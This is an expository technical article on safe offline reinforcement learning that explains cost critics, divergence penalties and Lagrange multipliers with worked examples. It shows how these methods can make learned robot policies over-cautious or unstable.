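# Safe reinforcement learning from fixed datasets: cost critics, divergence penalties and over-caution

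## What does it mean to learn a safe policy from a fixed dataset?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act from the rewards that follow its actions, usually by trial and error. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent cannot try anything out and must learn a better way of acting from a fixed dataset of recorded behavior. In safe offline reinforcement learning, every recorded step has a cost as well as a reward, and the learned behavior must earn high reward while keeping its expected total cost under a limit.

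Offline reinforcement learning exists because trial and error is often expensive or dangerous. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give medical treatment as an example. Clinicians would hesitate to treat patients with even a fully trained program, and using a partly trained one would be unacceptable, so the program has to learn from records of past treatment.

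Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021) study a simpler case in *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They use three simulated robots, each with a controller that chooses how much torque to apply to each joint at every step. The reward is for running or hopping forward, and the cost is the torque itself, since high torque shortens the life of the motors. For each robot, they recorded two controllers. One was trained to respect a cost limit of 30 and moved gently but got little reward. The other was trained for reward alone, and it got a lot but broke the limit. The dataset holds two million steps, half from each controller. The aim is to learn a gait from this data, without running the robot, that is faster than the gentle one and still respects the limit.

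Suppose, for illustration, that the gentle gait earns a reward of 1,000 with a total cost of 20, and the fast gait earns 3,000 with a cost of 60.

### Reward, cost and the limit

The standard model is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. It consists of states $s$ (here the positions and speeds of the joints), actions $a$ (the torques), a transition probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ that describes how the world responds and that the agent does not know, a reward $r(s,a)$, a cost $c(s,a) \ge 0$, a distribution of starting states, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that gives later steps less weight. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Running a policy produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions in one run, and the two quantities of interest are averages over trajectories:

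$$R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big], \qquad C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The problem is then to maximize $R(\pi)$ subject to $C(\pi) \le l$, where $l$ is the cost limit.

How strict a cost limit is depends on the discount. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a robot that incurs a steady cost of 0.3 per step accumulates a discounted total of $0.3/(1-0.99) = 30$, so a limit of 30 allows a steady cost of 0.3 per step. In *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) instead add up the undiscounted cost over a run of fixed length. A limit of 30 may therefore be much stricter in one paper than in another.

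The behavior policy $\pi_\beta$ is the policy or mixture of policies that produced the data. Xu and colleagues compute it by counting how often each action followed the recorded visits to a state. In the robot case, the result is a blend of gentle and violent torques that neither controller produced alone. Liu and colleagues suggest plotting every recorded trajectory as a point, with total cost on one axis and total reward on the other. The robot data would form two clusters, one low on both axes and one high on both, and a good safe policy ought to lie between them.

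### Critics, and what goes wrong without new data

Most methods in this field rest on critics. A critic is a learned function that estimates the future total from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. Safe methods train two of them, a reward critic $Q_r$ and a cost critic $Q_c$. Both obey a Bellman equation, which ties the value of one step to the value of the next:

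$$Q_r(s,a) = r + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s')}\big[Q_r(s',a')\big], \qquad Q_c(s,a) = c + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s')}\big[Q_c(s',a')\big].$$

Training uses the equation to update the critics' estimates. For example, if a recorded step has a cost of 0.4 and the cost critic estimates a future cost of 29 from the next state, the target is $0.4 + 0.99 \times 29 = 29.11$. If the critic's current estimate for the recorded state and action is 25, the update moves it toward 29.11. After many such updates, the estimates should agree with one another and with the recorded rewards and costs. Training alternates these updates with updates that shift the policy toward actions the critics rate well.

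The weak point is the action $a'$, which comes from the policy under training, whereas the state, action, cost and next state all come from the dataset. The policy may choose an out-of-distribution action, meaning one that is rare or absent in the data for that state, such as a torque that nobody applied there. The critic then has to extrapolate, so its estimate is unreliable. Even random errors tend not to average out, because training pushes the policy toward actions with the highest estimated reward, and among unfamiliar actions those are disproportionately the ones whose reward the critic overestimates. Selecting for low estimated cost likewise favors actions whose cost the critic underestimates.

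In ordinary reinforcement learning, the robot corrects this mistake by trying the overrated torque, falling over, and lowering its estimate based on the new data. Offline, it gets no new data, and the inflated value feeds into the targets for earlier states. Levine and colleagues reproduce an experiment showing this effect, in which a standard actor-critic method (one that trains a policy and a critic together) learned from fixed data for the simulated half-cheetah. Its performance first improved, then got sharply worse as training went on. This resembles overfitting, but more data did not generally prevent it.

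That failure happens during training. Another happens when the robot runs, because the learned policy reaches states that are not in the data and its errors there lead it further from the data. Levine and colleagues illustrate this with a bound for plain imitation, where a program learns from perfectly labeled examples and errs with probability $\epsilon$ per step on states like those in the data. Over $H$ steps, the best guarantee on its expected number of mistakes grows as $H^2\epsilon$. With labels for the states the program reaches, it grows as $H\epsilon$. For a run of 1,000 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the first expression equals 1,000, or a mistake at every step, and the second equals 1. The bound describes a worst case, and real systems often do better.

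### Measuring distance from the data

The usual remedy is to keep the learned policy close to the behavior policy, so that the critics evaluate only actions similar to those in the dataset. This requires a measure of distance between the two policies' action distributions, and three are common.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence averages, over the actions that the learned policy takes, how much likelier they are under that policy than in the data:

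$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi, \pi_\beta) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\big[\log \pi(a \mid s) - \log \pi_\beta(a \mid s)\big].$$

If half the recorded actions in a state are gentle and half are violent, a policy that always takes the gentle action has a KL divergence of $\log 2$, about 0.69, from the data.

The $f$-divergences are a family that includes KL. Each applies a convex function $f$, with $f(1)=0$, to the ratio of the two probabilities:

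$$D_f(\pi, \pi_\beta) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\beta}\left[f\left(\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_\beta(a \mid s)}\right)\right].$$

The choice $f(x) = x\log x$ gives the KL divergence, and $f(x) = (x-1)^2$ gives the chi-squared divergence.

The maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, compares samples from the two policies by means of a kernel $k$, a similarity score that is high for nearby actions and falls toward zero for distant ones. With $a, a'$ drawn from $\pi$ and $b, b'$ from $\pi_\beta$,

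$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(\pi, \pi_\beta) = \mathbb{E}[k(a,a')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(a,b)] + \mathbb{E}[k(b,b')].$$

Researchers now include a limit on such a distance in the problem statement itself. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism* (Tabbara and Sibai, 2025) and *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) both state the problem with a cost limit and a bound on $D(\pi, \pi_\beta)$. The robot's owner cares about motor wear, not about whether the new gait resembles the old ones. The distance limit is there only because the critics are unreliable away from the data, so a policy can be optimal under both constraints and still fall short on the owner's problem, which has only the cost limit. Levine and colleagues make a similar point about offline learning in general,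 that every policy near the behavior policy may be much worse than the best one the data would allow.

### The Lagrange multiplier

A constrained problem is awkward to solve by gradient steps, so most methods turn the constraint into a price. They form the Lagrangian

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(C(\pi) - l\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0,$$

and look for the policy that maximizes it and the multiplier $\lambda$ that minimizes it. In practice the multiplier rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while there is slack.

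Suppose, using the invented figures, that $\lambda$ is 40 and the agent chooses between the two recorded gaits. The fast gait scores $3{,}000 - 40 \times 30 = 1{,}800$ and the gentle one $1{,}000 + 40 \times 10 = 1{,}400$, so the agent picks the fast gait and exceeds the limit by 30. With a step size of 0.5, the multiplier rises by 15 to 55. The fast gait now scores 1,350 and the gentle one 1,550, so the agent switches. The gentle gait stays 10 below the limit, so the multiplier drops by 5 to 50, where both gaits score 1,500.

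Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, explain why the method suits limits on expected total cost. Expected totals are additive, so if $\lambda$ is fixed and reward and cost share the same discount, the penalized problem is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with reward $r - \lambda c$, and existing algorithms apply. Offline, however, the true $C(\pi)$ is unavailable and must be estimated. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a biased estimate moves the multiplier the wrong way, and the resulting policy can be unsafe or too cautious.

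### Limits on the average and limits at every step

At $\lambda = 50$ the agent could also choose its gait at random before each run, using the fast gait with probability 0.25. Its expected cost would be $0.25 \times 60 + 0.75 \times 20 = 30$, which meets the limit exactly, and its expected reward would be 1,500. However, a quarter of its runs would have a cost of 60, twice the limit. This may well be safe if the cost measures motor wear, since wear adds up over many runs and the average is what matters to the owner, but it is plainly unsafe if the cost measures collisions with pedestrians.

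Researchers call a limit on the average a soft constraint and a limit that must hold at every step a hard one. Xu and colleagues deal only with soft constraints. Wachi and colleagues catalog seven formulations in all, of which four mark out the range:

| What the limit applies to | Formula | What it still permits |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost | $\mathbb{E}[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t] \le l$ | Costly runs, if cheap ones offset them |
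| Chance of any unsafe state | $\Pr[\text{some } s_t \text{ is unsafe}] \le \delta$ | A small share of runs with violations |
| Total cost of each run | $\Pr[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t \le l] = 1$ | Costly moments within a run |
| Cost of each step | $\Pr[c_t \le \xi] = 1$ for every $t$ | Nothing above $\xi$ at any time |

Limiting the expected number of unsafe steps also limits the probability of entering an unsafe state at least once, because that probability is never larger than the expected number. For example, a policy that averages at most 0.05 unsafe steps per run has at most a 5% chance of any violation. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds this into the cost function. For a run with time steps 0 to $T$ and a tolerated probability $\delta$, each unsafe state has a cost of $1 - \delta/(T+1)$ and each safe state has a cost of $-\delta/(T+1)$. Without discounting,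 the total cost is the number of unsafe steps minus $\delta$, so keeping its expectation at or below zero guarantees that the probability of a violation is at most $\delta$. With a discount factor $\gamma < 1$, the probability can exceed $\delta$ by an amount of order $\delta T(1-\gamma)$.

A policy can meet the chance limit without meeting the average limit that replaces it. Suppose a robot falls in one run out of a hundred and then lies in an unsafe state for 500 steps. Its probability of violating safety is only 1%, but it averages five unsafe steps per run, so it passes a 5% chance limit and fails the average limit. The average limit is therefore stricter, and it can reduce reward even when there is no learning error.

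Costs are never negative, so setting the limit on expected cost to zero rules out all violations. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states its problem this way, as $C(\pi) = 0$. In *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024) consider soft constraints unacceptable where safety is critical, but they also identify two problems with the hard constraint. A learned estimate of cost almost never equals exactly zero, so applying the constraint literally leaves very few policies to choose from. Some states are also infeasible, meaning no policy starting there can avoid every future violation, so the hard-constrained problem has no solution in those states.

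### Three meanings of "sub-optimal"

Xu and colleagues wrote that simple combinations of a safety method with an offline method "can only learn sub-optimal solutions". A solution is sub-optimal only relative to some standard, and papers in this field use at least three.

One way to judge an offline agent is to compare it with the best safe policy in the real environment. Suppose that a gait absent from the recordings would earn a reward of 2,400 at a cost of 30. An agent that misses this gait is sub-optimal by that standard, but the fault lies in the data rather than the algorithm. Levine and colleagues set this issue aside because it may be impossible to discover high-reward regions that the dataset lacks.

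A fairer comparison is with the best safe policy that the data cover, meaning one that visits only states and actions well represented in the dataset. Xu and colleagues also use this benchmark in their theory, comparing their method with the optimal safe policy learnable from the dataset. No single recording has to show the whole policy, because it can be learned by stitching, which means joining good segments of different trajectories. For instance, it could combine the fast gait's stride where it needs little torque with the gentle gait's landing where the fast one strains the motors. Stitching is also why an engineer would not simply delete the damaging runs and imitate the rest. Hu and colleagues argue that deletion often removes the high-reward steps along with the unsafe ones.

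Sometimes, though, the complaint is that training does not converge. When Xu and colleagues combined an existing offline method with two multipliers, one for cost and one for distance from the data, the multipliers rose in turn to enforce their separate constraints until the reward critic had little influence on the policy. Zheng and colleagues trace such instability to training the policy and both critics together, which lets small errors in one spread to the others. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) finds the same fault in Constraints Penalized Q-learning, the method Xu and colleagues proposed as a replacement, because it also involves a minimization and a maximization that work against each other. Better optimization might fix this kind of failure without any change to the constraints.

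Over-caution belongs to the comparison with what the data cover. Write $\Pi_D$ for the set of policies that the data cover and $\hat\pi$ for the learned policy. The best safe reward within reach is

$$R^*_D = \max\{R(\pi) : \pi \in \Pi_D,\ C(\pi) \le l\},$$

and the over-caution of $\hat\pi$ is the shortfall $R^*_D - R(\hat\pi)$, where it is positive. Breaking the limit is a separate fault, of size $C(\hat\pi) - l$ where that is positive. If stitching could reach 2,000 at a cost of 30, and the learned policy earns 1,200 at a cost of 18, then 800 of its shortfall is over-caution. The further 400 that separates it from the unrecorded gait is the price of the dataset. A policy can also commit both faults at once, with a reward of 1,200 at a cost of 45.

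A cost well below the limit does not prove that a policy is over-cautious, since the best available policy may also stay well below it. Over-caution is measured by how far the policy's reward falls short of $R^*_D$, which nobody knows exactly outside small constructed examples, but the recorded data give a lower bound. In the robot example, a coin toss between the two recorded gaits earns 1,500 within the limit, so a learned policy that earns 1,200 is over-cautious by at least 300, and by more if stitching could earn a higher reward within the limit.

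## How are a cost critic and a divergence penalty combined, and why can the result be sub-optimal?

The method that Xu and colleagues criticize uses two critics and two limits. It looks for the policy with the highest estimated reward among those that keep estimated future cost under the cost limit and stay within a set distance of the data:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{B},\,a\sim\pi}[Q_r(s,a)] \quad \text{s.t.} \quad \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{B},\,a\sim\pi}[Q_c(s,a)] \le l, \qquad D(\pi,\pi_\beta) \le \xi.$$

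Here $\mathcal{B}$ is the dataset. The owner's problem fixes $l$, but the divergence limit $\xi$ is a setting of the algorithm. Xu and colleagues describe $\xi$ as an "approximately chosen small value", and much of their argument depends on how small it is.

The formulation is still in use despite the criticism. *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization* (2025) describes a cost multiplier plus a KL limit as the typical way to pose the problem. *OSIL* (2026), an imitation method that infers costs from examples of undesirable behavior, also combines a cost critic with a KL limit.

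### One round of training

The Lagrangian now has two multipliers, $\lambda$ for the cost limit and $\alpha$ for the divergence limit:

$$L(\pi,\lambda,\alpha) = \mathbb{E}[Q_r] - \lambda\big(\mathbb{E}[Q_c]-l\big) - \alpha\big(D(\pi,\pi_\beta)-\xi\big).$$

Training repeats four steps:

1. Draw a batch of recorded steps, sample the next action from the current policy, and move both critics toward their Bellman targets.
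2. Change the policy so as to raise $Q_r - \lambda Q_c - \alpha D$ on the states in the batch.
3. Compare the estimated cost $\hat C$ with the limit and set $\lambda \leftarrow \max(0,\ \lambda + \eta(\hat C - l))$, where $\eta$ is a step size.
4. Do the same for divergence, with $\alpha \leftarrow \max(0,\ \alpha + \eta(D - \xi))$.

*SGPC* (2026) describes the usual recipe for safe reinforcement learning from stored experience as the same alternation between policy and cost multiplier. The rule in step 3 also appears in *Lagrange Multiplier*, a documentation page for OmniSafe, a library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms. There, $\hat C$ is the average cost of complete runs, whereas offline it comes from the cost critic.

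The two multipliers can change at very different rates. Suppose the estimated cost is 34 against a limit of 30, the divergence is 0.08 against a limit of 0.05, and both step sizes are 0.1. Then $\lambda$ rises by 0.4 and $\alpha$ by 0.003. Each step size has to suit the units of its constraint, and a poor choice lets one constraint dominate for long stretches.

The cost limit in this objective also differs from the owner's. $C(\pi)$ counts cost from the start of a run, whereas the objective averages future cost over all recorded states, including late ones with little cost still to come. In a run of 100 steps with a cost of 0.4 per step and no discounting, the future cost is 40 at the start but averages about 20 over the run, so a policy can meet a limit of 30 in the objective and exceed it in use. If the data contain many costly states that the learned policy would never visit, the average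 instead overstates its cost and the policy gives up reward unnecessarily. Keswani and colleagues avoid this mismatch by defining the limit over starting states.

The divergence limit can similarly apply to every state or to the average across states. *OSIL* starts with a KL limit on every state but replaces it with a limit on the average, because the per-state limit is intractable. Under an average limit, a policy can depart far from the data in a few states if it imitates the data closely in the rest.

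### BCQ-Lagrangian and BEAR-Lagrangian

Xu and colleagues built two versions of the combined method as baselines, each by adding a cost critic and a cost multiplier to an existing offline algorithm.

The first starts from batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), which Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) proposed in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* for problems with reward alone. BCQ trains a generative model, a conditional variational autoencoder, to produce actions like those recorded in a given state. To act, it draws $n$ candidates from the model, adjusts each by at most $\Phi$ using a second network, and takes the candidate with the highest value under the reward critic. This is plain imitation when $n=1$ and $\Phi=0$, and it approaches ordinary Q-learning over all actions as $n$ and $\Phi$ grow. These two settings take the place of $\xi$ and BCQ has no explicit divergence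 term, so BCQ-Lagrangian needs only one multiplier, for the cost.

BEAR (bootstrapping error accumulation reduction) does have a divergence limit. In *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019) train several reward critics and have the policy maximize the lowest of their estimates while keeping its average MMD from the data below 0.05. They estimate the MMD from a few sampled actions, and four or five worked slightly better than ten. They chose MMD because, with few samples, it roughly tests whether the policy's actions lie within the range of the data and is less sensitive to how often each action occurs. An MMD of 0.05 is therefore not comparable with a KL of 0.05.

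The policy objective in BEAR contains the term $-\alpha(\mathrm{MMD}-\xi)$. According to the documentation of d3rlpy, a library for offline reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ shrinks whenever the MMD is below the threshold $\xi$. BEAR-Lagrangian also subtracts $\lambda Q_c$, so it has both multipliers and most closely matches the four steps above.

Liu and colleagues implemented both methods for their benchmark with a more elaborate rule for $\lambda$. They use a PID controller, a standard device from control engineering, which sets

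$$\lambda = K_P\, e + K_I \sum e + K_D\, \Delta e,$$

where $e$ is the estimated cost minus the limit, the sum runs over past updates, and $\Delta e$ is the latest change. Their gains are 0.1, 0.003 and 0.001. If the estimated cost stays 10 above the limit for 100 updates, the first term contributes 1 and the second contributes 3, for a multiplier of 4. Once the cost returns to the limit, the first term vanishes at once and the second remains. The plain rule in step 3 has only the accumulating part, so it reacts late and tends to overshoot.

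### The policy that a KL penalty produces

When the divergence is KL, step 2 has an exact solution. Take one state, hold both critics fixed, and maximize

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\big[Q_r(a)-\lambda Q_c(a)\big] - \alpha\sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_\beta(a)}$$

over probabilities that add up to one. With a multiplier $\mu$ for that last condition, setting the derivative with respect to $\pi(a)$ to zero gives

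$$Q_r(a)-\lambda Q_c(a) - \alpha\Big(\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_\beta(a)}+1\Big) - \mu = 0,$$

and solving for $\pi(a)$ gives

$$\pi(a\mid s) = \frac{1}{Z(s)}\,\pi_\beta(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{Q_r(s,a)-\lambda Q_c(s,a)}{\alpha}\Big),$$

where $Z(s)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Each action's share of the data is multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward and shrinks with its cost. A large $\alpha$ flattens these factors and returns the policy to the data. A small $\alpha$ concentrates it on the action with the best penalized value.

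As long as $\lambda$ is finite and $\alpha$ is above zero, the factor is positive, so an unsafe action that appears in the data keeps some probability. Suppose that half the recorded actions in a state are unsafe, and that they earn the same reward as the safe ones but have a cost 1 higher. The ratio $\lambda/\alpha$ must reach $\log 99$, about 4.6, to cut their share to 1%, and about 9.2 to cut it to 0.01%. The policy may still meet a limit on average cost, although a 1% chance of an unsafe action at each of 1,000 steps means an average of ten unsafe actions per run.

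The same formula also lowers the probability of a good action that is rare in the data. If one action is twenty times as common as another, the rarer one's penalized value must be higher by $\alpha\log 20$, about $3\alpha$, for the two to become equally likely. An action that never appears in the data gets probability zero, however good it is.

A similar formula appears in safe reinforcement learning with live interaction, where it does less harm. OmniSafe's *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* gives the solution for a method that measures KL from the current policy. The current policy changes with every update, so the factors from successive updates multiply. If the critics' values stay the same, ten updates have the same effect as one update with $\alpha$ ten times smaller, and a rare good action can become common. In offline training, $\pi_\beta$ is fixed, so further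 rounds change the critics, but each policy update still starts from the recorded frequencies.

The exponential also magnifies errors in the critics. With $\alpha = 0.5$, overestimating an action's reward by 1 multiplies its weight by $e^2$, about 7.4. A common way to train toward this kind of solution is to imitate each recorded action with an exponential weight. Keswani and colleagues show that the variance of the policy update then grows exponentially with the error in the estimated advantage (how much better an action is than the state's average). Practitioners usually cap the weights, which bounds the variance. But all actions at the cap then get the same weight, so the policy cannot favor the best of them.

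### The 2021 argument

Xu and colleagues give three reasons why the combined method should do badly on data that mix safe and unsafe behavior.

One argument is that the limits on divergence and cost can conflict. A policy that satisfies the divergence limit would match how often each action appears in the data. If many of those actions are unsafe, the policy will take them too and may exceed the cost limit.

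Xu and colleagues accept that deleting the unsafe controller's data would make the two constraints compatible, but it would also remove high-reward steps that stitching could use. As an invented example, suppose a gentle run consists of a stride that earns 1 and a landing that earns 0.5, both at no cost. A fast run consists of a stride that earns 2 at no cost and a landing that earns 1 at a cost of 1. If both runs pass through the same mid-air posture, an agent could join the fast stride to the gentle landing and earn 2.5 at no cost. If the fast run is deleted, the best an agent can learn from the remaining data is the gentle run, which earns 1.5. Deleting only the costly step would keep the fast stride, but in real data a cost often appears some time after the action that caused it.

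Their last reason is that the two multipliers rise alternately, which they observed in BEAR-Lagrangian. When the policy breaks the cost limit, $\lambda$ rises and pushes the policy away from the unsafe part of the data. The divergence then exceeds its limit, $\alpha$ rises, and the policy moves back toward the data and its unsafe actions. The rising multipliers dilute the reward, and some software makes this explicit. OmniSafe adds a cost multiplier to TD3, an actor-critic method, and divides the policy's loss by $1+\lambda$, so the reward term's weight shrinks as $\lambda$ grows.

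The first of these reasons would lead to a policy that breaks the cost limit, and only the other two would lead to one that gives up reward. The conflict alone therefore isn't enough to show that the method is "too conservative".

### A worked example with three actions

A problem with one state and one decision is small enough to solve exactly and shows how large each effect is. The rewards and costs are known, so the critics make no errors.

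| Action | Share of the data | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.50 | 1 | 0 |
| Costly | 0.45 | 3 | 1 |
| Rare | 0.05 | 2.5 | 0 |

The behavior policy earns a reward of 1.975 at an expected cost of 0.45, well above the limit of 0.1. Without a divergence limit, the best policy that meets the cost limit takes the costly action 10% of the time and the rare one 90% of the time, for a reward of $0.3 + 2.25 = 2.55$.

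Any policy that respects the cost limit must cut the costly action's share from 0.45 to 0.1 or less. The cheapest way to do so, in KL, is to cut it to exactly 0.1 and leave the other two in their original proportion. This gives

$$0.1\log\frac{0.1}{0.45} + 0.9\log\frac{0.9}{0.55} \approx 0.293$$

nats, the unit of KL with natural logarithms. For any $\xi$ below 0.293, no policy satisfies both constraints. Above that, the closed-form solution gives the best policy for each value of $\xi$:

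| KL limit $\xi$ | Plain | Costly | Rare | Reward | $\alpha$ | $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.293 | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 1.32 | unbounded | unbounded |
| 0.3 | 0.78 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 1.37 | 3.8 | 9.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 1.65 | 0.93 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 2.00 | 0.56 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.82 | 2.43 | 0.32 | 1.9 |
| 2.45 or more | 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 2.55 | 0 | 0.5 |

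All these policies have a cost equal to the limit. They differ only in how they divide the remaining 90% between the plain action and the rare one. A divergence limit of 1 nat keeps the policy taking the plain action 37% of the time, although the rare one earns more and has zero cost. The resulting shortfall is 0.55. If an action with a 5% share counts as covered by the data, the whole shortfall is over-caution. A policy can therefore be over-cautious even when its cost equals the limit.

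The multipliers also show how the constraints interact. In the last row, $\lambda$ is 0.5, which matches the true trade-off between reward and cost, since moving one unit of probability from the rare action to the costly one gains 0.5 in reward and adds 1 in cost. With $\xi = 0.3$, $\lambda$ is 9.4. The costly action is equally harmful in both cases, but the second needs a larger penalty because the divergence term pulls the policy back toward the action's 45% share in the data.

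Cloning only the safe data does worse than any row in the table. With the costly action deleted, the plain and rare actions have shares of 0.91 and 0.09, and imitating them earns 1.14. This policy lies 0.60 nats from the full dataset, a distance at which the combined method would earn 1.74. Deletion itself loses little here if the agent then optimizes, because it could always take the rare action and earn 2.5, only 0.05 below the best possible. Almost all of the loss in a single decision therefore comes from imitation, but deletion causes larger losses in longer tasks, such as the stride and landing.

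BCQ's way of staying close to the data gives a similar trade-off. Suppose that $\Phi$ is zero and $\lambda$ is 2.7, and that the agent draws $n$ actions from the data and picks the one with the highest $Q_r - \lambda Q_c$. It then picks the rare action whenever it draws one. With $n=10$, it does so 40% of the time, and the expected reward is about 1.60. With $n=50$, it does so 92% of the time, and the expected reward is about 2.38. The cost is close to zero in both cases.

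### How far the argument reaches

The divergence limit forces the policy to match the data exactly only when $\xi = 0$. For larger values, how much the limit conflicts with avoiding unsafe actions depends on how much of the data is unsafe. If unsafe actions make up a share $p$ of the data in some state, a policy that avoids them entirely must have a KL divergence from the data of at least $\log\frac{1}{1-p}$ there. That is 0.11 nats when a tenth of the actions are unsafe, 0.69 when half are, and 2.3 when nine-tenths are. A limit of $\xi = 0.2$ would cause no conflict in the first case and a severe one in the last.

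When the two limits conflict, the policy breaks at least one of them. In the three-action example with $\xi = 0.05$, both multipliers grow without bound. If they use equal and very small step sizes, and the policy moves to its exact optimum after each step, the policy settles at a cost of about 0.20 and a KL of about 0.14, which breaks both limits. The rare action stays at a tenth of the plain action's share, as in the data, so the difference between their rewards no longer affects the policy. Xu and colleagues describe this dilution, which occurs here even with perfect critics and a well-behaved optimizer. The policy earns about 1.51, more than the policies in the first two rows of the table, because it takes the costly action twice as often as the limit allows.

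The conflict also depends on treating divergence as a limit. Many offline methods instead give the divergence penalty a fixed weight, which leaves the cost limit as the only constraint. With $\alpha$ fixed at 1 in the example, $\lambda$ rises to about 3.7, where the policy meets the cost limit and earns 1.62. More generally, $\lambda$ can always rise far enough to meet the cost limit, provided the data include some action with a low enough cost. The policy is still over-cautious, since 1.62 is well short of 2.55, but this is a smaller problem than having no solution.

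The constraints may not conflict on the robot data, since half the steps come from the gentle controller, which respects the cost limit. Let $w(s)$ be the gentle controller's share of the recorded actions in state $s$. Since $\pi_\beta$ gives every action at least $w(s)$ times the probability that the gentle controller gives it, the gentle controller's KL from the data is at most $\log\frac{1}{w(s)}$. This bound is zero in states that only the gentle controller reached and about 0.69 where the two controllers contributed equally. A policy that copies the gentle controller can therefore stay safe and close to the data throughout its own runs.

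The objective averages over all recorded states, including those that only the fast controller reached, where gentle actions are rare. In those states, copying the gentle controller adds a lot of divergence, and copying the fast one raises the estimated cost. A robot that starts gently and stays gentle would never reach them, so part of the conflict between cost and divergence comes from the averaging. A method that weighted states by how often its own policy visits them would face less of this conflict. Kumar and colleagues acknowledged a related weakness in 2019, writing that methods that constrain actions can be overly conservative compared with methods that constrain the distribution of states, especially on data from mixtures of policies.

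With a moderate $\xi$, the cost limit is within reach and the price is lost reward. The example suggests an easy cure, which is to set $\xi$ to 2.45 or more. But the cure works only because the rewards and costs there are known. When the agent has to estimate them, a looser limit lets in more actions with unreliable estimates. Kumar and colleagues make this trade-off precise for reward. Let $\Pi$ be the set of policies that the constraint allows. In lightly changed notation, they bound the long-run gap between the learned policy's value and the optimum by

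$$\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big[\kappa(\Pi)\,\bar\delta + \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,b(\Pi)\Big].$$

The term $b(\Pi)$ measures the reward lost because the constraint excludes the best policy. The term $\bar\delta$ is the critic's error on the data under the worst policy in $\Pi$, and $\kappa(\Pi)$ measures how far the allowed policies can move from the recorded states. Loosening the constraint lowers $b$ and raises $\kappa$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound multiplies $b$ by 100 and $\kappa\bar\delta$ by 9,900. These are worst-case factors, and real errors rarely compound so badly, but they explain why designers accept some bias to keep errors down. A cost critic's errors can compound in the same way, and they can cause the policy to exceed the cost limit as well as lose reward.

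KL is a crude way to strike this balance because it depends on how often an action occurs relative to others and ignores how many times it occurs. In a dataset of 20 decisions, the rare action appears once, so a policy that relies on it depends on a single observation. In a dataset of two million, it appears 100,000 times, and its average reward and cost are known very precisely. A policy that takes the action 90% of the time has the same KL in both cases, although caution that makes sense with the small dataset is over-caution with the large one. In a robot task, the count is less informative because states almost never repeat exactly and the critics must generalize between them, but the penalty still does not loosen as the dataset grows unless someone loosens it by hand.

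### Bias in the objective and instability in training

The losses in the table come from the objective, so even a perfect optimizer would incur them, and more training would not help. The zigzag learning curves that Xu and colleagues report may instead come from an unstable optimizer, which can miss a good solution that the objective allows.

Their baselines suggest that both causes contribute. They attribute the zigzags in BCQ-Lagrangian to much the same problem as in BEAR-Lagrangian, but BCQ-Lagrangian has no divergence multiplier, so its zigzags cannot come from two multipliers alternating. Overshoot in the cost multiplier alone could produce the same pattern. The policy's cost rises above the limit, $\lambda$ climbs until the cost is well below the limit, and then $\lambda$ falls again.

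BEAR can also be unstable when there is no cost. Kumar and colleagues report that its performance sometimes declines in long training runs. *Uncertainty Weighted Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes numerical instability in BEAR on some narrow datasets, where the critic's estimates did not match the rewards the policy earned. Some of BEAR-Lagrangian's problems may therefore come from BEAR itself.

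Large multipliers are not conclusive evidence either, because an exact solution also has them when the two constraints are barely compatible. With $\xi = 0.3$ in the example, the correct values are 3.8 and 9.4, which leave the reward signal weak. In a working optimizer, the multipliers level off. If they keep climbing, the constraints may be incompatible or the critics may be drifting. If they oscillate around a steady level, the step sizes are a more likely cause.

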